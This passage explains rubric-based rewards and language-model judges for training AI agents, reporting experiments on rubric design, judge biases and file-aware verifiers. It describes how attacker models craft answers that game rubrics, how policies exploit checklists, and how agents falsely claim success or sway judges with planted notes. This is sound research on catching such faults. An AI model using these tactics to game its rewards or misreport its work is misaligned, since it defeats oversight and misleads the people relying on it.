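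Gunjal and colleagues turned these rubrics into rewards in two ways. In the explicit version, the judge checks each criterion separately and a program adds up the weights of those met: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10. With 16 attempts per question and an average of 7.5 criteria, the explicit version needs about 120 judgments per question, while the implicit version needs 16.

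The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, trained with GRPO, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. In the first of three main baselines, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 with no rubric. In the second, it also saw the reference answer. The third used the same four general criteria, such as correctness and concision, for every question.

The implicit version did best overall. Its relative improvement over marking without a rubric was up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Its advantage over marking with a reference answer was small but consistent. The four general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question, which fits the finding in *RubricRAG*.

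A second experiment helps separate the rubric's effect from the reference answer's. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, which already had physicians' rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall mark, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Overall mark with a reference answer | 31.7% |
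| Generated rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Generated rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Compared with a plain overall mark, adding either a rubric or a reference answer gained about 8 points, and adding both gained 12. The paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better than marking with a reference answer, but its table shows a difference of only 0.3 points.

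Having enough criteria seems to have mattered more than weighting them well, at least for these questions. In another set of runs, rubrics with every type of criterion scored 37.2% with importance labels and 38.8% without them. Rubrics with only the essential criteria scored 34.9%.

GPT-4o-mini graded both the training attempts and the HealthBench answers, so part of the HealthBench gain could come from learning to write answers that this judge scores highly. GPQA-Diamond questions have fixed answers, so this can't explain the gain there. The experiments involved single written answers, with no tools or files, so they are only indirect evidence about agents.

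### Checklists for everyday requests

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to ordinary chatbot requests. They took 130,000 requests from a public collection and had small models write answers of varying quality to each. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, then listed the ways such answers could fail and turned these failures into yes-or-no questions with importance weights from 0 to 100.

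The same large model served as the judge. For each checklist question, it gave a score from 0 to 100, and Viswanathan and colleagues averaged 25 such scores to reduce random variation. Where a program could test a requirement exactly, such as the presence of a certain word, they averaged the program's result with the judge's score.

For each request, they used these scores to compare two answers, and they kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion. They then trained on those pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of GRPO. DPO makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

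Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way improved its performance on all five benchmarks tested. On InFoBench, which measures how many of a request's requirements an answer meets, it rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. When the judge gave overall scores without a checklist, training lowered its InFoBench score to 76.1%. This is a fairly clean test of the checklist, since the judge and the training method were the same.

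The comparison with reward models is more mixed than the title suggests. Training with Skywork, a leading reward model, produced a better policy than training with checklists on two tests of general conversation, with a large margin on AlpacaEval (a win rate of 44.8% against 36.2%). But on two tests of following precise instructions, training with Skywork made the policy worse, while training with checklists improved it.

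Specific questions can help a judge tell a good answer from a bad one. In one example, two models had to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. One translated it correctly, and the other gave a string of fragments in several languages. Without a checklist, the judge gave both answers 100. With a checklist that asked whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the fragments 0. The program that checked the language passed both answers.

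### What a list adds and what it leaves out

A rubric shows the developer why an output got its reward. If the refund agent's emails score 0.79, the developer can see from the individual criteria that they leave out the amount, which an overall mark of 7 out of 10 would not show. A rubric is also easy to adjust. If false promises turn out to be more harmful than expected, the developer can change the penalty from −4 to −10 without collecting new comparisons and training another reward model.

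Rubrics also make judges more accurate. Gunjal and colleagues had judges of several sizes score 3,027 good medical answers and deliberately worsened copies. With a rubric, judges of every size gave the good answer the higher score more often, and small judges gained the most. Rubrics did not always help much in training. A policy judged by a 7-billion-parameter model reached 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without, but with a 14-billion-parameter judge the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%.

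The main objection is that a rubric rewards what is easy to list. An email can politely give the reason and the amount but put both after three paragraphs of apology, so the customer stops reading before reaching them. The developer can add a criterion about order, but won't think of every possible fault. Adding up points also treats the criteria as independent. In the email rubric, courtesy earns two points even if the reason given is false, although courtesy doesn't make a false reason any better.

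Some of the evidence supports this objection. In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that policies trained on checklists sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. They then added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, without excessive or irrelevant material, and in a suitable tone. The success of the implicit version in *Rubrics as Rewards* also suggests that a judge can catch things a fixed sum misses. The disadvantage of the implicit version is that it gives a single mark, so the developer can no longer see which criteria the answer failed.

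### Experts and models as authors

Expert rubrics take a lot of skilled work. For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 professionals with legal or financial qualifications or long experience in finance. They produced 1,100 tasks with 19,356 criteria in total and 10 to 30 per task. The expert who wrote each criterion first chose one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then a weight between −10 and +10. A second expert reviewed and edited the work.

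At the end, an independent expert accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. The expert was reviewing an existing list, and it is easier to agree with such a list than to agree on what to put in it. Two lawyers working separately from scratch could write quite different rubrics and still approve most of each other's criteria.

Experts agreed less on whether a given answer met the criteria. On 101 tasks, Cohen's kappa between two experts averaged 0.59. It averaged 0.61 between the GPT-4.1 judge and the experts, so the judge agreed with the experts about as much as they agreed with each other. When experts differ this often, a judge can't be expected to agree with them much more.

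Generated rubrics are far cheaper to produce in large numbers. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents about 110,000 of them, for science, medicine, writing, chat and instruction-following. Several models first write criteria for each request, guided by a sample answer and a list of principles for good rubrics. Another step merges the criteria and removes duplicates and conflicts. A model then compares two strong answers and adds criteria that separate an excellent answer from a good one. Without this step, the best attempts would all get similar high scores, and GRPO would have little to learn from.

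The medical and writing rubrics average more than 30 criteria. When Li and colleagues wrote new rubrics for the questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, the trained policy's HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. Better models probably explain much of this gain. On RubricHub's own medical questions, training with rubrics from a plain request to GPT-5.1 gave a score of 60.9, and the full procedure added only 5.3 points.

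Their best policy, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above GPT-5's 67.2, but scored 58.5 on GPQA-Diamond, well below GPT-5's 85.7. So rubric training made a small model very good at the kind of answer that medical rubrics reward, but didn't give it GPT-5's scientific knowledge.

Li and colleagues also compared judges with people on 940 criteria. Agreement (kappa) was 0.58 for a 7-billion-parameter judge and between 0.74 and 0.80 for judges with 30 billion parameters or more. Judges were less accurate on negative criteria. Leaving negative criteria out of training raised the HealthBench score from 63.2 to 66.2, but a policy trained this way is not penalized for adding unwanted material.

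Generated rubrics seem good enough to replace expert ones for some training. In the second experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, they did as well as the physicians' rubrics, but only when the generator could see a reference answer. This partly shifted the expert's work from writing criteria to writing answers. For an office task with many good solutions, a single reference answer may also lead the generator to require details that just happen to be in that answer.

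### Rubrics that fail before training starts

Some errors are visible in the rubric. In the published examples from *Rubrics as Rewards*, one medical pitfall item describes a mistake (the answer doesn't mention the risk of correcting acidity too fast), while a scientific one describes avoiding a mistake (the answer must not make a certain false assumption). Both have a weight of −1, so a program that applied the weights literally would deduct a point from a correct scientific answer.

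Other faults appear only when someone tries to get a high score with a bad answer. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides these into omitted criteria and underspecified ones. A rubric with an omitted criterion might check only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. An underspecified criterion might require a definition of a technical term without giving the correct definition, so a judge may accept a wrong one.

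*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests rubrics on questions that have no honest answer of the kind requested. Each of its 169 impossible tasks comes with a small set of documents and a question that pushes for a conclusion the documents don't support. A certificate, which the rubric's author never sees, lists the claims an honest answer may and may not make.

The test has four steps. A model writes a rubric from the question and the documents. A second model, the attacker, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible. A judge then scores this answer and an honest one. A checking model compares the attacker's answer with the certificate. The rubric fails if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and still scores at least as high as the honest one.

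One task requires a single exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no prevention trials and only very weak evidence about hospital patients. The rubric, written by a Claude Sonnet model, gave full credit on one criterion for answering 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials existed. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100. The honest answer, which explained that the documents don't support any such number, scored 36.

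On 150 tasks, this happened to 8% to 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of 11 models wrote them. Most of the failures were on tasks with too little evidence or conflicting sources. For three Claude models, rubrics failed on 52% to 60% of the first type and 16% to 24% of the second, but on none of the tasks with a false premise.

Qin and colleagues also selected 45 especially hard tasks, on which the failure rate ranged from 36% to 98%. A general rubric that asked for a decisive, well-cited answer and penalized hedging had a failure rate of 64%, and seven of the 11 models did no better than this deliberately bad rubric. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from a specific criterion, such as "report the score", exactly which unsupported claim to make. The four best models beat the general rubric, so specific criteria don't necessarily have this effect.

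Telling the rubric's author to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. Failures fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for a version of GPT-5.6 and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and not after correction for multiple comparisons. Rubrics made directly from the certificates never failed on the hard tasks. This suggests that good rubrics for those tasks are possible, though the checking model used the same certificates.

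The rates depend heavily on that checking model. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, one checker found failures on 33% of the tasks, another on 67% and a third on 76%. The ranking of the 11 models may be more informative than the percentages, but Qin and colleagues didn't test whether it holds under other checkers.

They also ran a small test without an attacker. For each of 18 hard tasks, a model that had never seen the rubric wrote five answers, and they used the rubric to select the highest-scoring one. In five tasks, none of the answers was honest. In the other 13, the selected answer was honest. A faulty rubric may therefore do little harm when it is only used to choose among a few ordinary answers. Reinforcement learning searches much harder for high scores, because each update moves the policy toward whatever has scored well so far.

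### Repairing a rubric by attacking it

A developer can use an attacker model to find the faults in a rubric and fix them before training. RubricArmor, built by Yang and colleagues, automates this. The attacker tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. The attack counts only if a judge gives the answer full marks and a second judge, which can't see the rubric, confirms that the answer has a serious defect. A repair model then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision if the bad answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria are intact. It stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row with no accepted change.

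For the refund email, an attacker might write a polite message that gives the true reason and the amount and promises nothing extra, but tells the customer to send the kettle back when the shop doesn't require it. This email would meet all four criteria and get a reward of 1. To fix this, the rubric would need a new criterion that the email imposes no conditions beyond the shop's policy.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, and counted how often the rubric gave that one the higher score. Across nine test sets, rubrics that a model wrote directly from the request did so 70.1% of the time on average, compared with 77.1% for RubricArmor and 74.0% for the best competing method. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the gain came mainly from better criteria.

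The attacks helped little unless the attacker wrote out the bad answers. When it only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7%, barely better than with no attacks. A model that criticizes a rubric without writing out bad answers can report faults that don't exist, and changing the rubric to fix them may penalize good answers.

Yang and colleagues then trained three small Qwen models with GRPO on 2,000 everyday requests. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by a small margin. On one general benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.05 with RubricArmor, against 71.62 with the closest competitor and 68.11 before training. The trained models also improved on physicians' criteria from HealthBench that were not used in training, which makes it less likely that they had only learned to exploit their own rubrics.

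The attacker, the second judge, the repairer and the reviewer all ran on the same language model. If that model hasn't learned that a claim is false, the attacker is unlikely to try it, and the second judge is unlikely to flag it as a defect. A human expert or a model from another developer could catch some of these errors, but would add to the cost of every rubric.

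## Language-model judges for office work

A good rubric produces a useful reward only if the judge applies it correctly. In office work, the evidence may be in a formula, deep in a slide deck or in an email the agent sent, so a judge's accuracy depends on what it is given as well as how well it reasons.

### What a judge receives and returns

A judge receives the task, the agent's attempt and grading instructions, and usually returns a verdict with a short explanation. It can score one attempt at a time or compare two and choose the better one. Scoring a GRPO group of eight attempts takes eight judgments, while comparing every pair takes 28. Comparisons suit methods such as DPO, which learns from pairs.

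Small changes to the judge's format can affect the trained policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained Qwen models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. They tested each choice of format in 16 comparisons, covering two policies, two judges and four test sets. Asking the judge for its verdict before its reasons produced the best policy in 12 of the 16. This may be because when a weak judge writes its reasons first, a mistake in them can lead it to the wrong verdict.

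The judge can check one criterion per call or the whole rubric at once. Checking the whole rubric at once costs less because the judge reads the attempt only once, but it lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made the smaller judge more lenient, mainly toward criteria near the start and in the middle of the list.

Grouping several criteria in one call seems to reduce a judge's accuracy more when the judge has more to read. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human verdicts on 2,458 criteria. For research reports of about 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), grouping the criteria made little difference. For coding trajectories of about 49,400 tokens, all six judges tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. Taking the majority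 of three to five repeated verdicts improved accuracy, but further votes added little.

A vote among different judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and the evidence on this conflicts. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined the most confident errors of Jev, a cheap judge that returns probabilities instead of text. Ordinary language-model judges repeated 96% of those errors, whereas independent judges would have repeated about 50%. Most of their tests used rating scales, which the judges may all have interpreted differently from the human raters, so a second judge may be more useful on clear yes-or-no criteria.

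### Known biases

Some errors come from how an answer is presented. *Position bias* is a judge's preference for an answer because of its place, such as first of two. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) measured it by swapping the answers in 439 comparisons and subtracting the rate at which a judge's verdict changed when it was given the same prompt twice. After this correction, swapping changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for two judges from 2024, and at most 6% for five judges from 2026.

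*Length bias* has traditionally meant a preference for longer answers. In the same experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five judges from 2026 punished it. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, each newer judge changed at least 5 more verdicts in 100 than chance would explain. This is still a bias, because the judge rejects the better answer for its wordiness instead of judging its content.

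*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favor text from its own model. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) compared judges' scores for three models' responses and found that judges tended to rate their own responses more favorably. A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better, so some research reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses questions with known answers to separate bias from real differences in quality. This matters for training because developers often take the policy and the judge from the same model family, as Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues did with their Qwen checklists.

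Judges can also mistake a confident tone for accuracy, but invented citations mislead them far more. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) worded wrong answers assertively and correct ones hesitantly. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. Invented citations lowered Gemma's accuracy to 51.0%, close to chance, and Claude's to 78.8%. A warning in the prompt raised Gemma's accuracy to 74.8% and Claude's to 90.6%.

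The judge's explanation doesn't reliably reveal such influences. In tests of assertive wording, *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that 48% to 67% of explanations followed the cue when judges used the standard prompt.

Judges can still be biased when they have access to the evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four agentic judges a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the attempt and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it. In one case, the judge queried a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had moved to a new system, but then deferred to the supposed expert and failed the attempt. When two Claude judges changed a right verdict to a wrong one, they had stated the right conclusion before abandoning it in 67% to 75% of cases.

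Even a note whose writer admitted to only skimming the attempt reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. Developers should therefore keep earlier verdicts out of the judge's prompt. When Brown and colleagues inserted the note into the trajectory as one of the agent's own messages, it had about half as much effect, so an agent's claims about its work could also sway a judge.

### What a file loses when it becomes text

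The simplest way to have a language model judge a workbook is to convert the workbook to text first. Suppose a cell contains the formula `=SUM(B2:B11)` and displays 48,200. Many converters pass on only the number, so the judge can't tell whether the agent wrote a formula or typed 48,200 by hand. The difference matters because only the formula updates the total when someone corrects a sales figure in B2:B11.

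A judge that sees only a spreadsheet's displayed values can't check some of the criteria in *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of junior investment bankers' work. One criterion requires a sensitivity table, which shows how a result changes with its assumptions, to use Excel's Data Table function or equivalent formulas.

Conversion also removes links and layout. The method in *FinSheet-Bench* (2026) keeps only the top-left value of merged cells and drops colors, bold type, borders, column widths and references to other sheets. Text extracted from slides similarly doesn't show that a label covers part of a chart. *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may fail even to locate a plain value, returning the wrong one for row 3, column 4 of a table with 100 rows and five columns.

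A screenshot of a spreadsheet shows the layout but not the formulas behind it. The judge in *Finch* (2025), a finance and accounting benchmark, therefore receives text and screenshots of the changed sheets, and can detect when an agent has replaced formulas with fixed values. The judge in *MBABench* (2026) caught a similar fault in a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, where the agent had calculated the results outside Excel and pasted them in. All the numbers were correct, so the file would have passed a check of the values alone.

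### Four ways to inspect the work

In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), Dücker, Kumar and colleagues at the company Handshake AI compared four verifiers that give the judge different kinds of access. They built one of them, Gandalf.

| Verifier | What the judge works from | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric | The trajectory, with all tool calls and their results, but not the files | One call per criterion |
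| Archipelago | A list of changed files and the contents a document service extracts from them | One call per criterion |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files that it locates and reads with its own tools | A fixed workflow of inspection steps |
| Gandalf | A protected copy of the agent's workspace | An agent that chooses its own checks |

A criterion might require that the revenue on slide 3 match the workbook's total, and that the total be a formula. AutoRubric can check this only if the trajectory includes the commands that wrote the cell and the slide. Archipelago can compare the two numbers, but the extracted contents may not include the formula. Agent-as-a-Judge can open both files, but its general file-reading tools don't easily recover formulas or layout. Gandalf can run code that reads the formula and the slide directly, then decide whether to check anything else.

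Gandalf starts only after the agent has finished. It works on a temporary copy under a separate user account, and its tools can't alter the agent's files or data, so it can't repair or damage the work it is grading. The judge receives the task, the criteria without their weights, the agent's final message and, optionally, a page of guidance on the field's conventions. For each criterion, it returns a verdict, its reasons and the evidence it checked. If it leaves out a criterion, the program sends that one back.

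### BankerVerifierBench

To compare the verifiers, Dücker and colleagues built BankerVerifierBench from 24 randomly chosen BankerToolBench tasks, such as valuing a company or modeling a merger. A BankerToolBench task takes a banker five hours on average. The dataset contains one attempt per task, half by Gemini 2.5 Pro and half by GLM-5. The rubrics have 67 to 128 criteria each, 2,464 in total.

Two practicing investment bankers independently judged every criterion using the original files. They agreed on 92.1% of the criteria (Cohen's kappa of 0.82), and a senior reviewer decided the final verdicts. The agents met 66.3% of the criteria.

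A verifier that marked everything as met would therefore be 66.3% accurate without finding a single fault. For this reason, the main measure is F1 on the unmet criteria:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here precision and recall measure how well a verifier detects unmet criteria, not successful attempts, so the verifier that marks everything as met scores 0. With Gemini 3 Flash as its judge, Gandalf found an average of 716 of the 831 unmet criteria and wrongly marked 111 others as unmet. Its precision was 86.6% and its recall 86.2%, for an F1 of 0.864.

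The table compares the four verifiers with the same model. The cost is what the model charged for grading all 24 attempts once.

| Verifier | F1 on unmet criteria | Wrong verdicts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 0.864 | 9.2% | $9.81 |
| Archipelago | 0.852 | 10.3% | $46.73 |
| AutoRubric | Below Gandalf's | 11.1% | $80.92 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 0.702 | 18.5% | $53.25 |

The difference in F1 between Gandalf and Archipelago is within the margin of error, so Gandalf's clear advantage with this model is its lower cost. It grades about half a rubric in each session and reuses what it has already opened. AutoRubric sends the whole trajectory again for every criterion. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, this cost $189 for a single task, and Dücker and colleagues stopped the run. At the prices in the table, grading a GRPO group of eight attempts at one task would cost about $3.30 with Gandalf and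 $27 with AutoRubric. Producing the 24 attempts cost $14.36, or about $4.80 for every eight, so an expensive verifier can cost more than the agent's own work.

Gandalf was also clearly more accurate than Archipelago with other models. It scored 0.883 against Archipelago's 0.742 with GPT-5.4-Mini, and 0.892 against 0.765 with GPT-5.4. Switching from Gemini to GPT-5.4 made Archipelago reject about 238 more criteria that the agents had met.

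F1 weights wrongly accepting a criterion and wrongly rejecting one equally, although wrong acceptances usually do more harm in training. With GPT-6.1 Sol as its judge, Gandalf's F1 was 0.849, slightly lower than with Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it wrongly accepted about 22 of the 831 unmet criteria and wrongly rejected about 266 of the 1,633 met ones. With Gemini, it wrongly accepted 115 and wrongly rejected 111. A developer worried mainly about reinforcing bad work might therefore prefer GPT-6.1 Sol.

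### Errors by type of check

Dücker and colleagues sorted the criteria by what the verifier has to do and calculated the share of wrong verdicts for each type, again with Gemini 3 Flash.

| Type of check | Criteria | Gandalf | Archipelago | Agent-as-a-Judge | AutoRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate a figure | 522 | 7.0% | 9.0% | 19.3% | 11.8% |
| Inspect appearance and style | 406 | 16.1% | 16.2% | 25.0% | 17.0% |
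| Match a value to its source | 399 | 4.8% | 5.3% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Find required parts | 322 | 4.9% | 7.0% | 13.6% | 7.0% |
| Trace a value between sheets or files | 227 | 15.4% | 14.5% | 28.8% | 14.1% |
| Check labels and headings | 223 | 9.0% | 10.3% | 16.0% | 9.7% |
| Check disclosures and written claims | 129 | 10.3% | 8.0% | 14.5% | 9.3% |
| Check dates and the order of periods | 123 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 12.2% | 11.1% |
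| Apply accounting rules | 113 | 10.9% | 13.0% | 23.9% | 16.2% |

AutoRubric did surprisingly well for a verifier that never opens a file. The trajectory often contains the evidence needed to judge the work, because it records many of the agent's steps in writing values and creating sections. The trajectory is less useful for checking appearance and accounting rules, which depend on the finished file.

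Gandalf had the fewest errors in seven of the nine types, but it was wrong on about one in six checks of appearance, and nearly as often when tracing values between sheets or files. Text conversion tends to destroy these properties, but a judge that can open the original file may still inspect them poorly. For comparison, the two bankers disagreed on 7.9% of criteria. At least one of them was wrong each time, so a single banker was wrong on about 4% of criteria on average, or more if the reviewer also corrected verdicts on which both agreed.

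### Batch size, guidance and extra tools

Judging many criteria together reduced Gandalf's performance less than that of the judges Peng and colleagues tested on coding trajectories. This may be because an agentic judge can return to the files for each criterion instead of keeping everything in view at once. Gandalf's F1 rose from 0.858 with 64 criteria per session to 0.880 with 16, while the cost of grading all the tasks rose from $9.87 to $25.72. Smaller batches did not raise F1 further. With four criteria per session, F1 was 0.870 and grading cost $71.85.

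Dücker and colleagues then tested the judge with and without two features: the page of guidance on banking conventions, and access to the agent's specialized tools for market data and company filings. F1 stayed between 0.873 and 0.881 in all four combinations, with no clear gain from either feature. The guidance did make the judge stricter, so it found more of the unmet criteria but also raised more false alarms.

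The extra tools may have been redundant, because the agent's workspace often contained the data it had looked up, and many criteria state the expected value. In every version, the judge could open the files and run code on them, so the experiment doesn't show whether that access matters.

RewardKit, a separate verifier that also sends an agent into the workspace, provides better evidence for direct access. With each of the same four GPT models, its F1 was within 0.012 of Gandalf's, and it cost 24% to 44% less. The approach therefore doesn't depend on the details of Gandalf's program.

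### When the result is not in a file

The second dataset, OpenClaw, has 396 criteria from 24 personal tasks, such as managing a calendar and coordinating with contacts. Success often depends on whether the agent sent a message or created an event. Handshake AI has not released the dataset, so others can't repeat the test.

| Verifier, with Gemini 3 Flash | F1 on unmet criteria | Wrong verdicts | Cost |
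|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 0.955 | 5.3% | $7.68 |
| AutoRubric | 0.934 | 7.6% | $1.43 |
| Archipelago | 0.842 | 21.8% | $1.53 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 0.827 | 19.8% | $12.12 |

These F1 scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones because 59.6% of the criteria here were unmet, and a verifier that rejected everything would score 0.747. Archipelago's error rate doubled, and nearly all its mistakes were wrong rejections. It rejected about half of the 160 criteria that the agents had met, probably because the extracted files contain little evidence of sent messages. In the refund task, such a verifier could wrongly conclude that an agent hadn't sent an email and penalize it. AutoRubric had access to the calls that sent messages and created events, and it performed nearly as well as Gandalf at less than a fifth of the cost.

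### Does a better judge train a better agent?

The software's description, *Gandalf the Grader*, presents it as a source of rewards for reinforcement learning, but Dücker and colleagues didn't train any agents with the four verifiers. They measured only the verifiers' agreement with people, on one attempt per task, so it is unknown whether Gandalf's advantage would lead to better agents.

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the judge GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate in all four settings when it rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of true or false, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models. Yet policies trained on the 0-to-10 ratings did better than those trained on true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons. The ratings produced fewer ties between attempts, which gave GRPO more differences to learn from. This benefit may be smaller in office work, where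 a rubric with 100 yes-or-no criteria already produces few ties.

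## Verifying tasks done through a screen

Programs that query a database and judges that open files need access to the data behind the software. A developer who trains an agent on someone else's website usually lacks that access and has only the trajectory, a record of screenshots and actions. A judge can work from this record alone, or a verifier can take over the screen when the agent stops and look for evidence missing from the record.

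### Choosing the screenshots

An attempt at a long task can contain more than 100 screenshots. A judge may overlook the important one if it is given all of them, but the last few may not include it.

*WebVoyager* (2024) introduced a benchmark of tasks on live websites and relied mainly on human reviewers who looked at every screenshot and action. It also described a cheaper automatic evaluator, in which a model that can read images, originally GPT-4V, decides whether the agent succeeded based on the task, the agent's final answer and the last *k* screenshots. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) used the last 15 screenshots and replaced GPT-4V with GPT-4o because OpenAI had deprecated GPT-4V.

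This evaluator doesn't receive the list of actions, so it depends heavily on the agent's final answer. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, found that these answers often contain false claims, which lead the evaluator to pass failed attempts. Their alternative, WebJudge, ignores the final answer and works in three steps:

1. A language model lists the task's key requirements, such as the location and rating in a restaurant search.
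2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge drops those below a set rating.
3. The model gives a verdict based on the task, the requirements, the remaining screenshots and the full list of actions.

WebJudge ignores the agent's answer, so if an agent finds the right price but reports the wrong one, WebJudge can detect the error only if the answer also appears among the actions.

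Xue and colleagues tested WebJudge on six agents, using 300 tasks on 136 websites. They tested WebVoyager's evaluator on only five of the agents, because the sixth doesn't give a final answer. At least two people labeled each attempt. With o4-mini as the judge, WebVoyager's evaluator agreed with the human labels 78.7% of the time, and WebJudge agreed 85.7% of the time, both on all six agents and on the same five. On attempts by OpenAI's Operator, which often took many steps, WebVoyager's evaluator agreed with the labels much less often as attempts got longer. WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high even at 80 steps.

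WebJudge needs a model call for every screenshot, which is expensive for long attempts. Xue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to select the screenshots, so each attempt needs only two calls to a larger model. Agreement rose slightly, to 87.0%. Three of the six agents had also supplied training data for the small model, but agreement on the other three was still between 84.3% and 87.3%.

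### How often a pass is a real success

An agreement rate doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) measured judges' precision and recall separately in *AgentRewardBench*. They collected 1,302 trajectories from four models on five web benchmarks and had six experts label them. When a second expert labeled some of the trajectories, the two agreed on success 89.3% of the time.

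| Verifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rule-based checks | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, reading a text outline of the final page | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reading the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, reading a text outline of the final page | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, reading a summary of all page changes | 52.5% | 82.4% |

None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the attempts each one passed were failures. The rule-based checks were more precise but missed 44% of the successes, often because of the kind of strict matching described earlier for scripted checkers. They also ranked some agents in the wrong order. On WebArena, Qwen2.5-VL had a higher success rate than GPT-4o according to the rule-based checks (29.5% against 25.6%) but a lower one according to the experts (33.3% against 42.3%).

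Many of the judges' errors came from accepting the agent's claims. One user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product from the first row but wrote that it had chosen the right one, and the judge accepted this. In another task, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent only added it to the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

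The judges also had to report side effects. When Lù and colleagues tested a GPT-4o mini judge with different inputs, only about 7% of its side-effect warnings were correct, so a developer who used those warnings as penalties would mostly punish harmless attempts. Adding the text outline to the screenshot lowered the same judge's precision on success from 64.5% to 62.1%.

Xue and colleagues later ran WebJudge on the same trajectories. With o4-mini, its precision was 82.0%, close to that of the rule-based checks, and it was nearly as strict. The experts had counted 55.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's WebArena attempts as successes, but WebJudge passed only 33.3%. Even if every pass was correct, it missed about 40% of the successes.

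### The Universal Verifier, step by step

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a more elaborate judge of recorded attempts built at Microsoft Research with the company Browserbase.

The verifier first writes a rubric from the task alone, without seeing the attempt. In early versions, one model call both wrote the rubric and scored the attempt, and the model tended to choose criteria that the attempt already met.

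A second call scores the criteria using only the text record of the agent's actions, without screenshots. This score is used later for comparison.

Next, a model rates every screenshot by relevance to each criterion, and the verifier keeps the few most relevant screenshots for each criterion. One task was to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon. The model rated screenshots from the middle of the attempt highest for identifying the product and the last screenshot highest for the purchase. WebJudge makes one selection for the whole task, so a criterion with only moderately relevant screenshots could lose all its evidence. Selecting screenshots separately for each criterion prevents this.

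A model then describes what the chosen screenshots show, and another call rescores the rubric with this evidence. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's claim, the screenshot takes precedence. A difference between the scores with and without screenshots can reveal an invented fact. In one attempt, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the page it had read gave 2.8%.

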